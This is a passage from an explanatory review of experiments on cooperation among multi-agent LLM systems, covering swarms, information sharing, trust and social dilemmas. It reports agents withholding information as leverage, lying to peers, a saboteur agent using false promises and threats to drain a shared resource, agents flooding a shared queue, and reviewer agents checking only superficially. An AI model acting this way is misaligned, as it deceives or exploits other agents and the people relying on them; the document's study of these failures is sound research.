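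The swarm's advantage may therefore have come largely from the freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Anthropic gave the agents this freedom and the forum at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed. Testing that would require agents that choose where to search but cannot communicate. The swarm's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The result also depended on the model, since a swarm built on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

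Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. However, those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found, so running the independent agents after the swarm would have added only nine more.

### Building one program together

The parts of a computer game depend on one another much more. Combat code depends on how the game represents characters, so a change to the characters can break combat. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each swarm ran on one of five Claude models and had a forum and a repository. In some prompts, Anthropic only told the agents to form teams and work together. In others, it listed the types of team to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing, or named one agent as chief executive and told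 the rest to take assignments from it.

All the games were bad, whatever the prompt. They ran at speeds people could not follow and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic therefore used two measures to compare how the agents worked together.

The merge fraction is the share of pull requests that agents had merged into the main version by the end of the run. A low fraction means much of the work never reached the game.

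Code sharing measures how far agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a proportion p of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − p, the proportion that others wrote. The agent's score is the average over all files, weighted by p:

score = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file, half of another and a tenth of a third scores (0 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 1.6, or about 0.21. One that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

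The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests. Many of these conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the median agent hardly edited any files that another agent had written. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high fraction of its changes and also shared a relatively large amount of code, though still fairly little in absolute terms.

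Anthropic may be too harsh in treating the separate files of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as a way of avoiding the problem. Human programmers also divide responsibility for the parts of a program, and an agent that owns a file can change it without waiting for anyone. The arrangement fails if the parts do not fit together, and neither measure can detect that. An agent could merge all its changes into a game that did not work, and Sonnet 5's game was also poor.

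The merge fraction also fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the two oldest models. Other experiments have also found limits to team size. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They estimate that total turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. By this estimate, a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven. This is an extrapolation, and it combines team arrangements that differ a lot at the same size.

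*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of agents that developed applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose once coordination dominated. Total token use, which the principal pays for, kept rising with the number of agents, so eight is the best size only when measured by tokens per agent.

### Identical agents make identical choices

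The agents in a swarm have to choose different parts of the work, which is hard when they are copies of one model with the same prompt. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them decided to create a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Presumably each had sensibly reasoned that the game needed a basic working loop first, but it was wasteful for 18 agents to choose the same task.

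This miscoordination can arise on the shared test server when both agents pick the even hours. People usually choose differently from one another because their backgrounds and tastes differ. Two agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so if all three match, they are likely to pick the same option even from a very large set. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject they liked, several agents across separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

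A forum does not necessarily prevent duplicate work. In another experiment, Anthropic told a swarm of agents to work together while each made something impressive of its own. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have told one another what they were doing, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. An orchestrator can prevent such duplication by giving each subagent a different part. Agents of equal rank need a rule for breaking ties, such as letting the first agent to claim a job on the forum keep it.

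Agents waste effort when they choose the same project, and they can stop a system from working when they all use a limited resource in the same way. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, they set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. Rivalry may also have contributed, since these agents had their own jobs to get through, but a mixture of more and less patient agents would probably have flooded the system less.

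Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models and are closest to the case where one developer deploys many copies of a model for one job. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and run on models from different companies.

### Where the work breaks down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven open-source systems that divide coding, mathematics and general tasks among agents. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 records to list 14 kinds of failure, and OpenAI's model o1 then labelled the full set. On a sample that people had also labelled, o1 agreed with them 94% of the time.

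About 44% of the failures were system design problems, such as repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that a task was complete (12.4%) and departing from the task's requirements (11.8%). Another 32% arose between agents, including cases where an agent acted inconsistently with its reasoning (13.2%), drifted off the task (7.4%) or guessed instead of asking for clarification (6.8%). Agents rarely withheld crucial information (0.85%). The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly or to finish it before stopping.

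A single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early, so these counts do not show how much harm came from dividing the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts the same list by whether a failure can occur between agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. According to the paper, repeated steps and lost conversation history require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Failure to integrate delegated work occurs in both kinds of team.

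Assigning an agent to check other agents' work did not ensure that it checked thoroughly. One of the systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and chief product officer. It produced a chess program that compiled and passed review but had bugs when it ran, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or contained leftover notes, even when their prompts called for thorough ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in forecasting, where agents worked in sequence and the later ones gave a confident probability without verifying that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

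Cemri and colleagues argue that better organisation would prevent many such failures without a better model. They changed ChatDev's workflow so that the product officer could no longer end a discussion before the chief executive agreed, which raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of whether the program met the overall objective raised it by 15.6%. Both tests used the same model, GPT-4o, so the gains came from the design. But many tasks still failed, and in Anthropic's game experiment, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, while newer models merged far more of their work. The results may be compatible, since Cemri and colleagues fixed specific faults they had already found, whereas Anthropic used prompts to give its agents a general structure in advance.

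### A shop with AI colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real deployment in which an agent gained AI colleagues. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claudius, a version of Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, the experimenters added two agents. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls.

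After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity continued in another form. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence", which didn't help the shop. The experimenters stopped this with firmer prompts.

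Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite its chief executive, Seymour Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgement. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

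Clothius was more successful, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Designing a T-shirt and restocking a fridge are also largely independent jobs, so the two agents had little to coordinate.

The shop was not a controlled experiment. During the second phase, Claudius also moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gained tools for tracking customers, stock and suppliers' prices. Some staff grew tired of pressing it for bargains. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer, but more realistic, and it did not require another agent.

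## Sharing information when helping is free

Agents that divide a task have to tell one another what they find. Cemri and colleagues seldom saw agents withhold crucial information. But in the simulation by Yadav and colleagues, several models withheld a lot of information, even though sending it was free.

### Ten agents and a hundred facts

The simulation makes helping as easy as possible. Its ten agents play for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent starts with ten pieces that the others lack. It always has two open tasks, each of which needs four specific pieces and pays $10,000. On its turn, an agent can consult the public directory, request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. It keeps a copy of whatever it sends.

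If xᵢₜ is the number of tasks that agent i submits in round t, and r is the revenue per task, the agent's own payoff is

Rᵢ = r × Σₜ xᵢₜ

and the total that the prompt tells every agent to maximise is

W = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

Sending a piece of information to agent j can raise Rⱼ, and therefore W, but leaves Rᵢ unchanged. This is a mild form of the instruction-utility gap, since agent i's score neither rewards nor penalises helping.

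The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is ready. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit its two tasks in the next, so ten agents can complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A scripted version of this policy completed 204, which serves as the optimum.

Eight models played the game five times each. The table shows the percentage of the optimum they reached, first when the agents made all the choices and then when one side of the exchange was automated.

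| Model | Agents choose everything | Requests automatic | Sending automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The weaker o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3. Across the eight models, performance barely correlated with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (r = 0.16). But eight models are too few to show that ability doesn't matter, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

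Extending the task to 30 rounds helped o3 only a little. It reached about 25% of the optimum, which rises with the number of rounds. Doubling the number of agents to 20 lowered the share of the optimum reached from 79% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Unwilling or unable

Agents could score badly because they refuse to help, or because they don't ask for what they need or don't submit their work. The last two columns of the table separate these explanations. With automatic requests, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to reply. With automatic sending, the agents only have to ask and submit.

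o3 did well with automatic sending but reached only 15% of the optimum with automatic requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, readily sent information but was poor at asking for it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were holding information back.

The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. Automatic requests should have made its work easier, but its performance fell from 50% to 17%, which the paper does not explain. When the agents made their own requests, o3-mini answered 95% of them. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents, or o3-mini may have responded better to messages that other agents wrote themselves.

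Withholding does not explain all of o3's shortfall either. With automatic requests, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with 100% when sending was automatic. Handling other agents' requests, or haggling over them, may have distracted its agents from their own tasks.

### Bargaining over something free

The prompt required each agent to write its strategy for the turn in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found it in 39.3% of o3's entries and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece with a value of 100 "will be a great bargaining chip". A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent planned to answer two requests first to build goodwill.

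The model had to fill in this field as part of its answer, so the explanations it wrote there may differ from the reasoning that led to its actions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be rationalising its choices, but argue that the patterns are consistent enough to be informative. The search was also crude, since it counted even harmless uses of the word "leverage".

The entries quoted by Yadav and colleagues suggest that the withholding was partly deliberate strategy and partly misunderstanding, although the researchers themselves regard it as strategy alone. A piece's value had no effect on the reward for a task, so a piece with a value of 100 was no more useful for bargaining than any other. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its copy anyway. The prompt told agents to "transfer"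 information, which may have suggested that they would lose it.

The entries also do not match the automation test results for every model. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained language of this kind, even though the test identified it as a model that withholds information. The two agree best for o3 and, to a lesser extent, for GPT-5-mini.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first added the best policy to the prompt as three steps: request, send, submit. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, a tenth of the revenue from a task. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' earlier thoughts. The table shows how each change affected the number of tasks completed.

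| Model | Step-by-step policy | Bonus for sending | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

According to the paper, explicit steps help models that struggle to carry out the task, and a bonus helps those that are unwilling to share. This fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus. But GPT-5-mini, also classed as unwilling in the automation test, gained more from the explicit steps. One of those steps was to send information to agents that requested it, so the steps may have addressed unwillingness too. The explicit steps were the best remedy for five of the eight models, and the only remedy that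 did not lower any model's average.

The sender's $1,000 bonus should make sharing worthwhile even for an agent that slightly prefers the others to fail. If each of the four pieces gets equal credit for the $10,000 task, the recipient gains $2,500, so by the rule from the test server example, an agent should share whenever w is above −0.4. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only 49% of the optimum and left 23% of its ready tasks unsubmitted, which again suggests that unwillingness was not its only problem.

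Hiding information had mixed effects. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparing revenues made some models competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 used the public signals to coordinate. Sonnet 4's result is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval overlaps the one for the original version. The 22% gain for o3 is also uncertain. The experimenters also removed three kinds of information at once, so the revenue board may not have been the cause.

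In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play repeated group games and varied only which agents could observe one another's past actions. Letting agents observe more of their peers helped the group or made no difference when the choice that attracted each agent also served the group, but it made the outcome worse when the two conflicted. A developer therefore has to know how the agents already behave before deciding what to show them.

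All eight models in the simulation by Yadav and colleagues date from 2025, and no replication with newer models seems to have been published. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments in which agents discuss a decision.

### Facts that only one agent knows

With a public directory, agents know whom to ask, but in most work they do not know what the others know. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, where the facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents must choose whether to evacuate to a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel or a hill with a driveway. They all know that the city and the town have good facilities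 and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The agents must combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks on 15 models. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups also struggled on the three tasks they were given, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 groups. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis of human studies found that groups spend much more time on information they all have than on information only one member has.

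Anthropic ran a similar test on several of its Claude models in August 2026. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These groups were still misled by the shared facts after discussing the choice.

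The main problem seems to be getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only from 23% to 47% on three tasks. A structured discussion worked better, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80%, even though nobody had told the agents that they held different facts. For two rounds before the group voted, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

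These agents had no separate scores and little reason to bargain, so their failures need another explanation. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, propose that agents often hide their disagreement. Suppose almost everyone in a group is wrong, so an agent with the right answer faces a majority against it. With probability c, it publicly agrees with the majority, and if it does so, there is a probability a that it adopts the majority's answer privately too. With probability 1 − c, it speaks up. This may persuade others to reconsider, although the agent may also abandon its own correct answer. If γ is the net rate at which such reconsideration leads to the right answer, the correct minority grows when

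(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the group can recover only if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 2026. They measured private answers with a separate question, which may not capture a model's deeper "beliefs". As the formula predicts, groups further above the threshold gained less from discussion, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four task sets. Agents hid dissent less often when told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed.

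However, when the experimenters forced agents to state their private answers publicly, only groups of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gained more from discussion. The other three models in this test already gave the same answers in public and in private, so hiding dissent was probably not the main problem for the newer models. Each agent could publish one of its notes per round, and models that reason before answering mostly chose notes that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, though a weaker model, shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion. The reasoning models' selective sharing is the nearest recent parallel to the withholding that Yadav and colleagues observed, but these agents behaved more like advocates for an opinion than like traders.

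It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Anthropic reports that more intelligent models do better on its test, with Mythos 5 far ahead of the rest. But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. They tested older models from four families, while Anthropic tested only Claude models, which may have been trained in similar ways.

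### Whom to believe

Sharing a fact helps only if the other agents believe it, but they should not believe every report. Anthropic tested how agents handle an unreliable source by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. Accuracy was lower when the scout's lying rate was higher. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Claude Sonnet models dropped to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a strategy of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it.

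Honest agents can spread another agent's lie. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5. Each agent had seen part of a sequence of moves, and the group had to work out where an object ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one agent lied, this fell to 14.2%, not counting the liar's vote. Part of the drop may come from lost evidence, because the liar was always an agent that had seen the object's final move. But honest agents also repeated the lie, and it continued to spread after the liar had left. Grok 4.5 had the best results when everyone was honest and the worst when one agent lied.

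That reversal illustrates why simply making agents more trusting, or less, is a poor solution. An agent that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that knows the decisive fact or the only one that is lying. Suppose the shared facts make an agent 80% confident in option A over option B, and one peer then reports something that would prove B right. Let t be the probability the agent assigns to the report being genuine, and suppose that a false report is no evidence for either option. The agent's confidence in B is then t + 0.2(1 − t), which exceeds one half when t is above 0.375.

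If the agent uses t = 0.5 for every peer, it accepts the report, which is right in a hidden-profile task but wrong if the peer is lying. If it uses t = 0.3, it rejects the report even in the hidden-profile task, where it should accept it. To do well in both cases, it needs a higher t for some peers than for others, based for example on whether their earlier reports proved accurate. People do this by monitoring others' reliability and motives, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls epistemic vigilance, and they can also rely on reputation and courts.

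Prompts often change how sceptical an agent is without improving its judgement. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested pressure from users rather than from other agents. It found that a safeguard that asked for evidence made agents give way less often, whether the user was wrong or right. Adding a sceptic to a group also has uneven effects. When Li and colleagues instructed one of four agents to be adversarial, accuracy on hidden-profile tasks rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

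A warning can still help if agents can check what they read. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to some of the agents answering questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. When the agents voted, a one-sentence warning that the passages might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passages were true. Those agents could probably compare a passage with what they had learned in training, whereas an agent in the evacuation task cannot check a colleague's report about the dam that way.

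## Cooperating when it costs the agent something

Yadav and colleagues' agents lost nothing by sending information, but helping others often requires an agent to give something up. An agent that leaves room on a shared server finishes less of its own work, and one that contributes to a common resource has less left for its principal. Almost all the evidence on how agents handle such trade-offs comes from simulated games, in which researchers can set what an agent gives up by helping and who benefits.

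### A public good with four agents

The public goods game is the standard model of a group that depends on voluntary contributions. Suppose four agents hold 20 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each agent gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each agent gets 24, but the free-rider also keeps its original 20 and ends up with 44.

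With N agents, an endowment e, contributions c and a multiplier α, the payoff of agent i is

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) × Σⱼ cⱼ.

Each unit an agent contributes returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 units to it, so it loses 0.6. The other three agents gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. An agent that gives each of the others' payoffs a weight w should therefore contribute when w is above 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, no matter what the others do. The threshold rises with the size of the group, to 0.56 for seven agents and towards 0.625 for very large groups.

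### When repetition makes sharing worthwhile

Even an agent with w = 0 may have reason to cooperate if it will meet the same partner again. On the test server, mutual sharing gives each agent 3 units of work per round, mutual grabbing gives 1, and an agent that grabs while the other shares gets 5. Suppose each agent shares until the other grabs once, and from then on always grabs. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one, for example the probability that there will be a next round. The agent then compares

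sharing for good: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

grabbing now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The agent gains 2 units by grabbing this round and loses 2 units in every later round. If the chance of another round is at least 50%, the expected loss is large enough to deter the agent from grabbing.

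A relative score removes this deterrent. With w = −1, mutual sharing and mutual grabbing are both worth 0 in every round, so an agent that grabs first gains 5 and loses nothing afterwards. No δ below 1 therefore makes sharing worthwhile. Between these cases, the minimum δ is (2 − 3w)/(4 − w). At w = −0.5 it is about 0.78, so agents that partly want their partners to do badly need a much longer future together to make sharing worthwhile.

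The argument also requires that the agents do not know which round is the last. In a known last round, a selfish agent grabs because there is no future cooperation to lose. Its partner can foresee this and so has nothing to lose by grabbing in the round before. The same reasoning, called backward induction, carries back to the first round. Tewolde and colleagues' experiments therefore used a random draw after each round to decide whether play continued. They found that repetition supported much less cooperation when agents' partners changed, since a new partner has suffered no harm to retaliate for.

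Agents must also remember what happened, but a longer memory does not always help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see. Without explicit reasoning, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time in a public goods game when it saw no history, but only 70% when it saw 80 rounds. In a trust game, its cooperation rose from 10% with no history to 54% with one round, then fell back to 10% with 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost all the time in the public goods game, however many rounds it saw. Llama-4-Scout may have cooperated less with long histories because they gave it more old defections to react to.

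### Retaliation and reputation

Grim trigger is also fragile. If each agent accidentally makes the wrong move in 10% of rounds, at least one agent makes a mistake in 19% of rounds, and cooperation lasts about five rounds on average. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well strategies written by language models perform when agents make such mistakes in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and turned them into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the same payoffs as the test server.

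Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies began by sharing and then roughly copied the opponent's last move. In games without mistakes, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 units per round against one another. Its aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 against them, because the cooperators retaliated. Against aggressive opponents, aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 and cooperative ones 1.55. By these figures, aggression is the better choice only when more than about 78% of opponents are aggressive.

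When Willis and colleagues added a 10% error rate, the average score of Claude's cooperative strategies against one another dropped from 2.99 to 2.07. Two agents that always tried to share would still have averaged 2.89 at that error rate, so most of the loss came from retaliation. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies did better, averaging 2.62.

The experimenters also let successful strategies spread through a population of 12. They repeatedly replaced a random player with a copy of another, copying higher scorers more often, until only one attitude was left. When a third of the players were aggressive at the start, aggression took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude's. When two-thirds were aggressive, the figures rose to 66% and 36%. Errors usually made an aggressive takeover more likely, perhaps because an occasional deliberate grab looked like an accident. A developer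 who releases cooperative agents into a mostly hostile market therefore cannot count on cooperation to spread.

Agents that never meet the same partner twice can't retaliate directly, but they can refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this with a donor game. In each round, a donor could give up some of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor saw what the recipient had given its previous partner, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

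Over the generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little. Whether cooperation grew among the Claude agents seems to have depended on how generous the first generation was. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the first generation donated an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it did not. Five runs are too few to locate a threshold, but the pattern fits Willis and colleagues' finding that the initial population matters.

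In a second version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude groups ended up richer than in the first version, and Gemini groups much poorer. Gemini agents punished recipients in 14% of encounters, and Claude agents in 0.06%. Such rare punishment could have had little direct effect on Claude's groups, so the threat of it, or chance variation between runs, must explain most of their improvement. Only the richer half of agents survived, so they had some reason to care about relative wealth, which makes Claude's generosity more surprising.

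### Sharing a lake

Many shared resources shrink when people take too much and recover when they hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of this problem. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. When the lake is full, the agents can therefore take 50 tons between them, or 10 each, every month without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

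None of the 15 models sustained the resource for 12 months in every run. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs across the three scenarios, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7. The smaller models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Without discussion, the better models overused the resource about 22% more.

Piatti and colleagues then tried to make agents consider what would happen if everyone did the same, by adding a sentence to each agent's memory. It gave a limit and said the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. The paper connects this to the moral principle of universalization, but the sentence also gave agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate. When models chose a catch alone, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the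 time. Models that were better at calculating the limit also kept the resource going longer. Many of these agents may have been willing to take less but unable to work out how much less.

A group of capable agents can still lose a shared resource if one member exploits it. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to groups of GPT-4o agents, and the number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

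In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the uncooperative agent more help by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write it a plan for one of six strategies, such as open greed, false promises, threats or panic buying, and revise the plan after every round. One of the group's four members was uncooperative. The table shows the average number of rounds the resource lasted, out of a maximum of 12.

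| Model | All cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models were perfectly stable as cooperative agents, although according to the paper's abstract this was true of cooperative agents in general. The other models often exhausted the resource even without a saboteur.

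A single greedy agent can empty the lake. One of the greedy plans was to take 25 units a month. If the other three agents keep taking 10 each, the total is 55, and a lake with the original rules runs out in the fourth month. The others could save it by cutting their catches to 8 each, for a total of 49, but the greedy agent would then get about three times as much as each of them for as long as it kept to its plan.

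Retaliating by overfishing is a poor answer because it hurts everyone, including the agents who kept to the limit. By contrast, an agent that stops sharing on the test server harms only its partner and itself. In one of the six strategies, the agent threatened to overfish in revenge, taking 40 units a round once anyone exceeded 8. This strategy was the least destructive of the six because the agent cooperated until someone broke the limit.

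Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any defences, and their saboteur was unusually effective because it revised its plans. System health, a combined score for survival, yield, fairness and restraint, fell to about half its normal level when the saboteur used a simple plan without checking or revision, and to 16% when it used the full procedure. The results show how vulnerable a group is to a determined exploiter, but not how often one would appear.

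### Copies that defect together

A group can also overuse a resource when no member is exploiting the others, if they all make the same selfish choice. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were in a social dilemma. An agent that asks more often improves its own chance of getting a job through but slows the system for everyone. In one run, the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Identical behaviour would have done no harm if all the agents had asked once a minute.

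Anthropic reports a similar failure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents that could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the payoffs or say which round this was. On the test server, an agent that plans to grab while its partner still shares expects 5 units instead of 3. If the partner is a copy with the same plan, both get 1. Backward induction could produce simultaneous defection if the agents knew when the game would end, since copies would probably all pick the same round to defect.

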